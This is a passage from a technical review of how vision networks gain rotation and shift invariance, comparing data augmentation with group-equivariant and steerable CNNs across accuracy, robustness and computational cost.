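| Central crop of random size | 67.84 | 4.35 |
| Fixed-size crop at a random position | 67.93 | 4.44 |
| Shift of up to 30% | 69.14 | 5.65 |
| Shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.30 | 5.81 |
| Random resized crop | 70.05 | 6.56 |

Shifts alone provide 86% of the full gain, which is surprising for a CNN because convolution is already equivariant to shifts. The researchers conclude that the benefit of random resized cropping comes more from varying position than from varying size. Varying size alone still gives two-thirds of the gain, but the two effects overlap. Size changes add only 0.16 points on top of shifts, while shifts add 1.46 points on top of size changes.

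Bouchacourt and colleagues located the main objects in ImageNet's training images and found that they varied more in size than in position, and that most were near the centre. This makes it even stranger that shifts help most, since objects in the test images are also rarely far off-centre. Perhaps shifts work mainly by making the training pictures more varied and so harder to memorise. The table gives natural accuracy, so it does not show how well these networks would handle shifted test images.

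### Choosing the range

A wider augmentation range makes the training pictures more varied but less like the test pictures. The network did better with shifts of up to 30% than with the fixed-size crop, which moves the frame by at most 16 pixels from the centre along the photograph's shorter side. But raising the limit from 30% to 50%, with random-size crops in both cases, lowered accuracy from 69.30% to about 67.5% in a single run.

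Accuracy also depends on how often each crop size is drawn. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the random resized crop between 8% and 100% of the photograph but changed the distribution of sizes within that range. With the usual uniform distribution, the average crop covers 54% of the photograph, and accuracy was 70.11%. When they favored small crops, lowering the average to 16%, accuracy dropped to 63.74%, about the same as with no augmentation. The network had trained mostly on enlarged fragments, while the test images contained whole objects. When they made nearly all crops large, with an average of 92%, accuracy was slightly lower than with the uniform distribution, at 69.32%, because the sizes varied too little.

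The same conflict between variety and familiarity could arise with rotation angles. If so, leaving some training images unrotated might protect natural accuracy. An experiment on crops can't settle this, and widening the range in the MIT experiments gave mixed results.

Training on a range of sizes doesn't guarantee invariance within that range. Bouchacourt and colleagues enlarged the centres of validation images by random amounts. The network trained with random resized crops lost less accuracy than the one trained without augmentation, but its accuracy fell even at the smallest enlargements, which were well within its training range. Zooming in also removes the surroundings, so even a network insensitive to size might have lost some accuracy.

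The experiments also included Augerino, which learns the range of each transformation from the data, along with the network's weights. A bonus in the loss rewards wider ranges. On ImageNet the learned shifts depended heavily on the size of that bonus, so a person still has to set the bonus, if not the range itself. The best setting gave shifts of about ±50% horizontally and ±37% vertically. Its accuracy of 67.22% was better than with no augmentation, but not meaningfully better than the 67.08% from a fixed 30% shift in the matching set-up. Augerino did worse when it learned both shifts and enlargements than when it learned shifts alone.

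The label sets a firmer limit. Suppose a 9 is exactly a 6 turned by 180°. If the pipeline rotates every digit by a random angle within ±r°, the rotated 6s and 9s share no orientation if r is below 90. At r = 120, half of the rotated 6s are identical to images labelled 9. At r = 180 all of them are, and no network can do better than guess between the two labels. With ten equally common digits, that would cap accuracy at 90%. Real handwriting is less symmetrical, so some clues remain even under full rotation, but limiting the range to ±30° avoids the problem. Mirror flips can also change a label, such as that of a road sign with an arrow pointing left.

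### Where the invariance comes from

To compare augmentation with other sources of invariance, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked at the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They measured the distance d between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy, and divided it by a baseline b, the typical distance between the features of two unrelated images, one of them transformed. The invariance score is

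(b − d) / b

A score of 1 means the transformation leaves the features unchanged, and a score of 0 means the copy is as far from the original as an unrelated picture.

Training raised the score for shifts. Most of that increase appeared even without augmentation, and random resized crops and flips added only a little. Training hardly changed the average score for enlargement, and it lowered the score for rotation. A plausible reason is that most ImageNet photographs are upright, so orientation helps to tell classes apart. The standard crop therefore can't replace rotation augmentation. These results fit the MIT finding that rotations did more damage than shifts.

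A trained vision transformer scored slightly higher on shifts than the trained ResNet-18, although it lacks convolutional layers, which process every position the same way. But the transformer was also much larger and more accurate on ImageNet (about 80%, against 70% for ResNet-18), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Before training, ResNet-18 was equivariant but not invariant to shifts, as expected from convolution.

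The researchers then looked for the transformations that distinguish photographs of the same class from one another. They transformed one image of a pair and checked whether its features moved closer to those of the other. No single transformation did this reliably across all classes. The best transformation for each class raised similarity by 3.36% on average, compared with 0.02% for the best single transformation across all classes. Only 22% of the best transformations for each class were geometric, and the rest changed colour or contrast. Rotation was the best transformation for velvet, wool, handkerchiefs and envelopes, which have no natural upright position.

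Classes also differ in how much they gain from cropping. On average, 12.3% of ImageNet's classes had lower accuracy with random resized crops than without. Accuracy dropped by 22 points for "cassette player" and by 21 for "maillot". The researchers found no pattern among the affected classes, and choosing a separate augmentation for each class brought no significant improvement.

### Rare classes

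In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that learns to ignore rotation in classes with many examples also ignores it in classes with few. They took Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, rotated each character once by a random angle, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had five. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes, so that no character was always the rare one.

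The Kullback–Leibler divergence measured how much a network's label probabilities differed between an image and its rotated copy, with zero meaning no difference. It was low for large classes and rose steadily as classes got smaller, so the networks had learned to ignore rotation for common characters but remained sensitive to it for rare ones. Showing the rare classes more often in the later part of training narrowed the gap between common and rare classes, but it remained large.

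Zhou and colleagues then gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of rotated versions. The pattern persisted, so the cause was mostly a lack of different angles in the rare classes. Augmentation can supply new angles if the pipeline rotates images from every class, whereas repeating the same five tilted images adds none. The problem is harder to solve for changes that software can't easily imitate, such as a new background.

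*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports experiments on synthetic images in which researchers controlled every transformation. When a network moved to a new task, its performance depended more on whether it had trained with the transformations needed there than on the number of training images, the architecture or the similarity of the classes. Because the images were synthetic, the results are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in photographs.

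### Average loss and built-in symmetry

Random augmentation adjusts the weights w to reduce an average over images x and transformations g:

E_x E_g [ ℓ(f_w(T_g x), y) ]

where ℓ is the loss and y the correct label. An average can be low even when some angles fail. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.01 everywhere between −30° and 30° except in a 2° interval, where its loss is 3 and it gives the wrong label. Its average loss is about 0.11. A second network has a loss of 0.15 at every angle and is always right. Training on the average favours the first network, and training on the maximum favours the second. The MIT group's augmented CIFAR-10 model had the same kind of weakness, since it did far better on random transformations than on the grid.

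For linear models with an ordinary convex loss, averaging over a whole group is enough to produce symmetry. Rotating all the weights together leaves the augmented loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, the average of the rotated weights, which is symmetric, does at least as well as any one of them. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) lists Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) among those who studied the linear case, in which augmentation and built-in symmetry are provably equivalent. This argument doesn't apply to deep networks because their loss is not convex in the weights.

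Elesedy and Zaidi's paper, *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, concerns the advantage of symmetry over an unconstrained model. The core of the argument is short. Let h be the correct answer, which doesn't change under rotation, and let f be a model's output. Write f̄ for the average of f over all rotations in the group and f⊥ = f − f̄ for what remains. If every orientation of an image is equally likely, the squared error splits into two parts:

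E[(f − h)²] = E[(f̄ − h)²] + E[(f⊥)²]

The cross term is zero because f⊥ averages to zero over the rotations of any image, while f̄ − h stays constant. For example, if the correct value is 1 and the outputs for the four quarter turns are 0.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the average squared error is 0.03. Replacing all four outputs with their mean, 0.9, reduces it to 0.01. Forcing symmetry removes the second part of the error, so it always reduces the total unless the model was already symmetric.

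The assumptions that rotation preserves an image's label and that all orientations are equally common can both fail for photographs. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9, and upright dogs are much more common than upside-down ones. A fully symmetric model may then discard information that a flexible one could use.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that if a single deep network's layers start out exactly equivariant and its architecture suits the group, idealised training on fully augmented data keeps them equivariant. But this state can be unstable, and a small disturbance may send the weights away from it. Nordenfors and Flinth prove that a sufficiently strong penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights pulls the network back. In a small test with quarter turns of MNIST digits, augmented networks drifted away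 from equivariance under a very weak penalty and stayed close to it under a moderate one. Networks trained without augmentation drifted even under the moderate penalty. Yang and colleagues' invariance regularisation instead penalises differences between outputs.

An ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks, has a stronger guarantee. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* proves that the average over infinitely many networks is exactly equivariant at every stage of training, even though the individual networks aren't. Every set of starting weights has an equally likely rotated counterpart, and augmented training treats the two alike, so their biases towards particular orientations cancel out in the average. This requires filters that keep their outline when rotated, as a square 3 × 3 filter does when turned by 90° but an asymmetric one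 may not. The proof also requires the transformations to form a group, so it covers quarter turns but not a range of ±30°. A real ensemble has finitely many members, so it only approximates the result, and every member has to be run on every picture.

### Measurements from 2026

Stochastic weight averaging is a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. It trains a network for some further passes after ordinary training and averages the weights from the end of each pass. The averaged network takes no longer to run than the original. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, 2026) tried this with networks trained on images rotated by quarter turns. For each test image, they counted how many of the four orientations received the most common label. The table gives accuracy and this agreement, both in per cent, before and after averaging.

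| Images | Network | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet (CNN) | 90.09 → 94.72 | 95.40 → 98.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet (CNN) | 65.89 → 74.93 | 87.91 → 96.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | ViT-S (transformer) | 61.59 → 76.27 | 88.71 → 95.95 |
| ImageNet-100 | ViG-Ti (graph network) | 72.36 → 72.19 | 91.10 → 93.00 |

Agreement is an average, so it understates how many images are affected. An image still scores 75% when one orientation disagrees. At 98.90% agreement, up to 4.4% of images could therefore change label under some quarter turn, and at 95.40%, up to 18.4% could.

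Part of the improvement reflects better networks, because more accurate networks also make more consistent predictions. The 15-point jump in ViT-S's accuracy suggests that it had not converged before averaging. But Huang and colleagues found that averaging reduced their measure of asymmetry by a larger factor than it reduced the ordinary loss in every image experiment, and ViG-Ti became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Their theory predicts this extra gain in consistency for very wide networks, and they checked its formula on artificial data. The accuracies in the table come from real images, but only for 90° rotations, which need no interpolation.

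Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) tested smaller angles in *SEIS*, comparing the features of CIFAR-100 images before and after rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% and slight changes of size. For each layer, they computed an equivariance score, which measures how well a linear formula can relate the two sets of features, and an invariance score, which measures whether the features also stay in the same arrangement. Training a ResNet-18 with the same kinds of transformation raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer.

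Augmentation thus made these networks less sensitive to small movements while preserving information about where things were. That information matters for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and so must locate objects as well as classify them. On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with such labels, augmentation raised equivariance from 0.44 to 0.63 in an early layer of the part of the network that rebuilds the full-size map.

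Lin and colleagues also found much lower invariance in a pretrained vision transformer, between 0.03 and 0.06, than in the final layers of several CNNs. These 2026 scores seem to contradict the earlier result for shifts, but they aren't directly comparable with it. They also cover rotation and size, and they leave out the transformer's class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches for the final label. A transformer's features can move with the image while its label stays stable.

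### Training time

Augmentation adds no computation at inference and, unlike worst-of-10, needs no extra passes through the network during training. It does add work to image preparation, which usually runs on CPUs while the GPUs train the network. If preparation is slower than training, the GPUs sit idle some of the time.

Bouchacourt and colleagues report that training ResNet-18 on four GPUs takes about 6 minutes with random resized crops and up to about 20 minutes with other augmentations, such as a 30% shift followed by a random-size crop. These times must be for one pass through the data, since 150 passes in 6 minutes would mean processing more than 500,000 images a second. All 150 passes would take about 15 hours and up to about 50 hours, respectively. The researchers used two generations of GPU, which accounts for some of the difference, but a slow image pipeline can still add hours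 that the network's FLOP count doesn't include.

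## Group-equivariant convolutional networks

Augmentation teaches a network about rotation through examples, and the network can still fail at angles or on classes that the examples covered poorly. Cohen and Welling changed the convolution so that the network responds predictably to a quarter turn even before training. Their group-equivariant CNN, or G-CNN, applies each learned filter under every transformation in a group. They built one version for the four quarter turns and another for the octic group, which adds reflections.

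### From one filter to four

At each position in the image, an ordinary convolutional layer multiplies the filter's values by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The first layer of a G-CNN does this four times with the same filter, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so one filter produces four feature maps.

This example uses a 2 × 2 filter with 1 and 2 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, and an image patch with 5 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The table gives the filter's response in each orientation, before and after the patch is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

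| Turn of the filter | Filter | Response to 5 1 / 2 0 | Response to the turned patch, 1 0 / 5 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 2 / 0 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 90° | 2 0 / 1 0 | 12 | 7 |
| 180° | 0 0 / 2 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 270° | 0 1 / 0 2 | 1 | 4 |

The turned patch gives the same four numbers, each shifted down one row except the last, which moves to the top. In a whole image, the responses also move to the patch's new position. The largest response is 12 for both patches, so a layer that keeps only the maximum over the four orientations gives the same result for both.

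The second layer receives four maps for every channel, so its filters need four slices, one for each orientation. Turning such a filter takes two operations: the software turns each slice, and it also moves every slice one place along the cycle of orientations. Suppose a filter responds to an upright eye above an upright mouth. After a quarter turn of the picture, the eye is beside the mouth and both lie on their sides. A filter with turned slices but no cyclic move would respond to upright features side by side, which is a different pattern. In symbols, the layer computes

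[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h Σ_k f_k(h) ψ_k(g⁻¹h)

where f is the input, ψ is the filter, k counts the channels, and g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation. If a turn u acts on the input, f(h) becomes f(u⁻¹h). Substituting uh for h in the sum then gives the old output at u⁻¹g, which is the old output turned by u. The substitution is allowed because, in a group, uh runs through every element exactly once when h does. The rotations between −30° and 30° don't form a group, so this argument fails for them.

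The other parts of the network need little change. An activation function that acts on each value separately preserves equivariance, as does a bias shared by all four maps of a channel. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), which applies the method to microscope images of tissue, describes a last step that depends on the task. A classifier pools over orientation and position to get one invariant answer, while a segmentation network pools only over orientation so that its label map still turns with the image.

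Cohen and Welling tested whether accuracy depends on where a network pools over orientation. They used rotated MNIST, which has 12,000 randomly rotated digits for training and validation and 50,000 for testing. A plain seven-layer CNN classified 94.97% of the test digits correctly. A G-CNN that pooled over orientation after every layer reached 96.79%, and one that pooled only after the last convolution reached 97.72%. This supports their argument that a network should retain the orientation of parts, such as eyes and mouths, until it has computed how they fit together.

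### Losing exactness when the map shrinks

A G-CNN can be exactly equivariant to quarter turns, but downsampling may break this, depending on the image size. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 filter moves two pixels at a time along a row of 32 pixels, with one pixel of padding at each end. Its centre falls on pixels 1, 3, 5, …, 31. After a half turn, those positions hold the original pixels 32, 30, 28, …, 2, so the filter is centred on the other half of the pixels. In a row of 33 pixels, the centres run from 1 to 33, and the filter is centred on the same pixels before and after the turn.

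A single such layer removes the guarantee of equivariance for the whole network. According to *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, networks of this kind became less equivariant as they trained, and they generalised significantly worse to unseen orientations than exactly equivariant ones. Cohen and Welling's residual network for CIFAR-10 shrinks its maps from 32 pixels to 16 with steps of two. With the common padding described above, it would be only approximately equivariant. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) designed downsampling layers that are equivariant to both shifts and rotations.

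### Steerable filters for finer angles

Turning a 3 × 3 filter by 45° would carry its corner from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), where there is no pixel. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, get round this by building filters from fixed patterns whose turned versions they can calculate. Each pattern is a ring around the filter's centre, with values that rise and fall in waves along the ring. With r as the distance from the centre and φ as the direction, the patterns come in pairs:

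exp(−(r − R)²/2σ²) cos μφ and exp(−(r − R)²/2σ²) sin μφ

Here R is the ring's radius, σ sets its thickness and μ is the number of waves around it. Turning the first pattern by an angle θ replaces cos μφ with

cos μ(φ − θ) = cos μθ cos μφ + sin μθ sin μφ

which is a mixture of the two original patterns. Training sets the weight of each pattern in the filter. The software can then produce the filter at any angle by mixing the patterns in new proportions, without interpolating between pixels. Filters with this property are called steerable.

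Weiler and Cesa put the requirement for a whole layer into one equation, which must hold for every turn g in the chosen group and every point x of the filter k:

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹)

The matrices ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how a rotation acts on the input and output channels at a point. If each channel has N maps for N equally spaced angles, the matrices shift the maps cyclically, which gives Cohen and Welling's construction with more orientations. Other matrices cover rotations by any angle. Some channels then behave like the two components of a vector, which mix when the image rotates.

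The table shows accuracy by number of orientations for networks with roughly equal numbers of weights, all trained on 12,000 digits. For rotated MNIST, training also included random rotations, so those results compare built-in symmetry plus augmentation with augmentation alone.

| Orientations | Rotated MNIST (%) | Upright MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional CNN | 97.13 | 99.09 |
| 2 | 98.68 | 99.13 |
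| 4 | 98.98 | 99.01 |
| 8 | 99.16 | 99.11 |
| 12 | 99.20 | 99.11 |
| 16 | 99.18 | 99.05 |

On rotated digits, most of the improvement comes from the first four orientations, and adding more than about twelve gives no further improvement. The best network that covered all rotations at once reached 98.99%, no better than the network with four orientations. On upright digits, where rotation invariance doesn't help, the differences are small and follow no clear trend.

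Steerable filters don't make equivariance to 45° rotations exact. Weiler and Cesa note that a square grid has only eight exact symmetries, the four quarter turns with or without a reflection. Any other rotation requires interpolating the image and approximating the filter. The outer pixels of a 3 × 3 filter lie in eight directions, 45° apart. In those directions, a cosine pattern with seven waves around the ring has the same values as one with a single wave, so a sampled seven-wave filter would look like a one-wave filter, but the software would rotate it as a seven-wave filter. To prevent this aliasing, Weiler and Cesa leave out patterns with many waves on small rings. For eight orientations on CIFAR-10, they also enlarged the filters to 5 × 5.

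The spacing between a network's orientations matters for small tilts. With N orientations, an image's tilt can be up to 180°/N from the nearest one, which is 45° for four orientations and 11.25° for sixteen. None of the groups in the table contains a 10° rotation, though more orientations may well make the network's response to it steadier.

### Accuracy on upright photographs

Cohen and Welling found that built-in rotation symmetry helped on CIFAR-10, even though its photographs are mostly upright. They replaced the convolutions in two existing networks with group-equivariant ones, keeping the number of weights roughly constant, and trained each network with and without mirror flips and small shifts. The table gives natural accuracy in per cent.

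| Network | Built-in symmetry besides shifts | No augmentation | Flips and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | None | 90.56 | 91.14 |
| All-CNN | Quarter turns | 91.16 | 92.33 |
| All-CNN | Octic group | 92.41 | 92.96 |
| ResNet44 | None | 90.55 | 94.39 |
| ResNet44 | Octic group | 93.54 | 95.06 |

Augmentation shrinks the octic ResNet44's advantage over the plain one from three points to 0.7, partly because the octic group already contains mirror flips, so flipped training images help the plain network more. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the ResNet44 figures. Without augmentation, the plain network reached only 86.90% and the octic one 91.94%, and with augmentation they reached 92.34% and 94.22%. The absolute numbers are therefore uncertain, but the octic network was more accurate in both sets of experiments.

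The plain CNN on rotated MNIST was also a weak baseline, because it was trained without augmentation. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) reports 96.50% accuracy for a plain CNN with augmentation, which closes more than half of the gap between the unaugmented CNN and the G-CNN, at 97.72%.

Rotation symmetry helps on upright photographs because small details such as edges occur at every angle even when whole objects don't. Weiler and Cesa therefore reduced the symmetry with depth. Their WideResNet is equivariant to eight rotations with reflections in its first block, four rotations with reflections in its second and only mirror flips in its third. This raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.13% to 96.87%. With AutoAugment, a learned augmentation policy, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 97.95%, so equivariance still helped under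 strong augmentation. Without AutoAugment, a variant that kept four rotations with reflections in the last block reached 97.09%.

Building in too much symmetry reduced accuracy on upright MNIST. A network invariant to sixteen rotations and their reflections scored 98.32%, compared with 99.09% for the conventional CNN, partly because some 6s and 9s, or 2s and 5s, look nearly the same after a rotation or reflection. Dropping the symmetry after the fifth layer raised accuracy to 99.32%. However, the network is then no longer guaranteed to give a rotated image the same label, so the gain in natural accuracy is not evidence of robustness to rotation.

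### What four orientations cost

Consider a plain 3 × 3 layer with 64 channels in and 64 out. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and uses each of them once at every position in the image, which makes 36,864 multiplications per position. A group-convolution layer in the middle of a network, with K channels per orientation and S orientations, has

3 × 3 × K × K × S weights

and needs

3 × 3 × (K × S) × (K × S) multiplications per position

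because the layer applies every filter in S orientations. The multiplications therefore always come to S times the number of weights. Designers usually keep either the weights or the total number of feature maps equal to those of the plain layer:

| | Plain layer | Four rotations, equal weights | Four rotations, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels per orientation | – | 32 | 16 |
| Feature maps in total | 64 | 128 | 64 |
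| Weights | 36,864 | 36,864 | 9,216 |
| Multiplications per position | 36,864 | 147,456 | 36,864 |

A layer equivariant to 90-degree rotations needs four times the arithmetic of an ordinary convolutional layer with the same number of weights, and its feature maps take twice the memory. If the two layers have the same width instead, they need the same amount of arithmetic, but the equivariant layer has only a quarter of the weights. For the octic group, which also includes reflections, the layer with the same number of weights needs eight times the arithmetic.

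Cohen and Welling use "negligible" to describe only the overhead of rotating the filters in group convolution. They estimate that the total computation is about that of an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set of filters. Weiler and Cesa's statement that steerable networks need no extra computation at test time applies to networks of the same width. The tables above instead compare the accuracies of networks with roughly equal numbers of weights, and at that size the equivariant networks do more arithmetic than the plain ones.

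Equivariant networks keep some of their accuracy gain without the extra computation. Weiler and Cesa also trained their equivariant WideResNet with about as many feature maps as the original. It reached 96.72% on CIFAR-10, while the original reached 96.13% and the wider equivariant version 96.87%. On STL-10, which has larger photographs and only 5,000 labelled training images, the plain network reached 87.26%, the equivariant network of equal width 89.43% and the wider one 90.20%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* reduces computation in another way, by splitting each group convolution into simpler steps. Its best octic ResNet44 had 1.88 million weights instead of 2.62 million and reached 93.28% without augmentation, compared with 91.94% for the full version.

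*GMR-Conv* (2025) reduces computation further by building filters from rings, each with a constant value, so the filters need no rotated copies. It reports speeds about three times those of ordinary convolution for large filters. But these rotationally symmetric filters respond identically to horizontal and vertical edges. In Weiler and Cesa's tests, a network restricted to such filters reached 94.79% accuracy on rotated MNIST, below the conventional CNN.

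### Measured running times

Timings on real hardware broadly agree with the arithmetic. *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters* (2022) reports average times per batch of CIFAR-10 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A plain CNN took 3.5 seconds in training and 0.2 in inference. Three G-CNNs took 12.0, 29.1 and 85.8 seconds in training, and 0.6, 1.3 and 3.7 in inference, depending on how many rotations their layers sampled. The fastest G-CNN took about three times as long as the plain CNN, and the slowest took about 25 times as long in training and 18 times as long in inference. These times depend on one research team's code and hardware. Transformers can use the same symmetry to reduce arithmetic, so the slowdown isn't inherent in equivariance.

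Training time depends on how many batches a network needs as well as on the time per batch. Weiler and Cesa found that steerable networks converged significantly faster on rotated MNIST than a conventional CNN with about as many weights, which they attribute to the conventional network having to learn every orientation of a digit separately. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), which studies a quantity from liquid-crystal physics, reports the opposite for wall-clock time. Ordinary networks of similar size reached their best state sooner than the equivariant ones, and with less variation between runs, although no equivariant network needed more than 100 minutes. A network can converge in fewer passes through the data and still take longer to train if each pass is slow enough.

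### Small rotations and shifts as an attack

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested whether built-in symmetry helps against small transformations outside the group. They rotated images by up to 10° in either direction in one-degree steps and shifted them by up to 3 pixels along each axis. Their attack success rate is the average share of these transformations that change a correct answer into a wrong one. This is close to an average-case measure and can't be compared with grid accuracy.

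They tested three equivariant designs, comparing each with a conventional network that had about the same number of weights. The G-CNN is equivariant to the octic group. The Harmonic Network, or H-Net, uses circular harmonics as filters and is equivariant to rotation by any angle. The Oriented Response Network rotates its filters during convolution, and only an ImageNet version was available pretrained. All figures are percentages, and lower success rates are better.

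| Dataset | Network | Natural accuracy | Success, rotation and shift | Success, rotation | Success, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN | 99.32 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 99.45 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | H-Net | 99.31 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-ResNet-44 | 93.9 | 70.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
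| ImageNet | Oriented Response ResNet-18 | 71.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

Dumont and colleagues conclude that networks equivariant to discrete rotations are significantly more robust to small rotations and shifts. The MNIST results support this, but the improvement probably doesn't come from the equivariance guarantee. The G-CNN gained more against shifts than against rotations, although group convolution adds nothing to the shift equivariance of an ordinary CNN. H-Net was the only one of the three designed to be equivariant to rotations of every angle, including 7°, yet it did worst by far, mostly because of shifts.

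The CIFAR-10 rates look wrong, because an average success rate of 88.4% would leave ResNet-44 at about the level of random guessing. The MIT group's network trained without random crops still classified 54.64% of randomly transformed images correctly, even though the shifts were as large and the rotations three times as wide. Dumont and colleagues found that every bird image had a success rate below 20% on ResNet-44, and inferred that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. A simpler explanation is that it labelled almost every transformed image "bird". It would then fail on nearly 90% of the images but almost never on birds, which is very close to what they observed. The failures also hardly depended on the angle (a correlation of 0.07). A fault in preparing the transformed images, such as missing normalisation of the pixel values, could produce this pattern. If so,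 the lower rates for G-ResNet-44 are weak evidence about geometric robustness.

On ImageNet, the success rate for combined transformations fell from 6.8% to 5.7%, a relative drop of 16%, although the paper's text gives 19%. The gain came entirely from rotation, since the Oriented Response Network did slightly worse under shifts.

In the same study, Xiao and colleagues' smooth warping attack fooled the CNN in 92.6% of attempts on MNIST, the G-CNN in 80.1% and H-Net in 77.7%, so equivariance helped a little. On CIFAR-10 the two networks were practically equal, at 83.4% and 83.1%. Pixel attacks defeated nearly all the networks, equivariant or not. Yang and colleagues later ran a better test of G-ResNet44 on the full grid of rotations and shifts.

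### Equivariance against augmentation

The value of built-in symmetry depends on what augmentation achieves with the same data. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) found that built-in symmetry had no significant advantage over augmentation in classification. They trained two small CNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images rotated by random angles up to 360 degrees. They then replaced the ordinary convolutions with group convolutions and, separately, added a spatial transformer, a module that learns to rotate the image upright.

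An ordinary network trained only on upright MNIST digits lost about 55 points of accuracy on rotated ones. Augmentation removed nearly all of that loss and lowered accuracy on upright digits by only one to two points. With augmentation, neither specialised design did noticeably better than the ordinary network. Without augmentation, one of the two group-convolution networks scored about ten points higher on rotated images than the other designs, so the built-in quarter turns did give some robustness to rotation.

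Several features of these experiments make it more likely that the networks would appear to perform equally well. The researchers used the test set to decide when training had converged, and they stopped one CIFAR-10 network early, at about 80% accuracy instead of the published 91%. They also present most accuracies only in charts, where a difference of a percentage point or two is hard to see. Weiler and Cesa used augmentation for every network in their comparison on rotated MNIST, and the network with four orientations still reached 98.98% accuracy, against 97.13% for a conventional CNN.

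The amount of data probably explains much of this disagreement. Weiler and Cesa had 12,000 digits, whereas the full MNIST training set has 60,000. Quiroga and colleagues describe an earlier design, Deep Symmetry Networks, that beat augmentation with fewer than 10,000 training examples and lost its advantage at about that number. Sharing a filter across orientations lets a network apply what it learns from one example at several angles, but a plain CNN can learn each digit at each angle if it has enough examples.

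Quiroga and colleagues also adapted a network trained on upright images to rotated ones by retraining only some of its layers. Retraining layers near the end recovered much of the lost accuracy, although retraining the last layer alone recovered less. The early layers had evidently kept enough information about rotated digits for the later layers to classify them, even though they were trained only on upright ones.

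In *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022) projected MNIST digits onto a sphere and compared ordinary CNNs trained on randomly rotated images with a spherical network trained on unrotated images and equivariant to all three-dimensional rotations. The CNNs classified digits about as accurately as the spherical network once they were large enough and had enough rotated copies to train on. A CNN with 5 million weights reached 97.49% accuracy, compared with 97.64% for a spherical network with 150,000 weights.

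In segmentation, the CNNs never matched the spherical network. Gerken and colleagues scored each network by the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over the digit classes. The spherical network, with 204,000 weights, scored 78.28% after training on 60,000 images. The CNNs levelled off well below that at about 240,000 images and didn't improve with up to 1.2 million. A CNN with 5.5 million weights did no better than one with a million. The gap remained with four digits on the sphere and with pictures of clothing. On unrotated images the larger CNNs slightly outperformed the spherical network, so they had enough capacity for the task itself.

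A classifier must give an image the same label at every orientation, which it can do by discarding orientation or by learning many separate patterns that lead to the same label. A segmentation network, however, must produce a new map for each orientation, correct at every pixel, so it fails if it has only learned to ignore rotation.

Unlike a flat photograph, the sphere had to be flattened for the CNNs, which stretches shapes near the poles, much as a world map enlarges Greenland. Turning the sphere moves digits towards the poles, so a CNN has to learn many distorted shapes as well as many angles. Gerken and colleagues confirm that their CNNs did much worse on digits near a pole. They chose plain CNNs to isolate the limits of augmentation, and they suggest testing ordinary networks adapted to the sphere. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the output and how much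 from the flattening. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Quiroga and colleagues, who classified flat images.

A third case suggests that the distorted map matters. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) trained CNNs to remove noise from three-dimensional images of molecules, where the output must rotate with the input. On this undistorted grid, a CNN with augmentation learned to rotate its output correctly even with 1% of the data, about 11,000 molecules. But removing noise is an easier test than segmentation, because the right output closely resembles the input, and a network that copied its input would be perfectly equivariant. When the same networks generated new molecules, only the larger networks trained on more data gave consistent results for rotated starting points.

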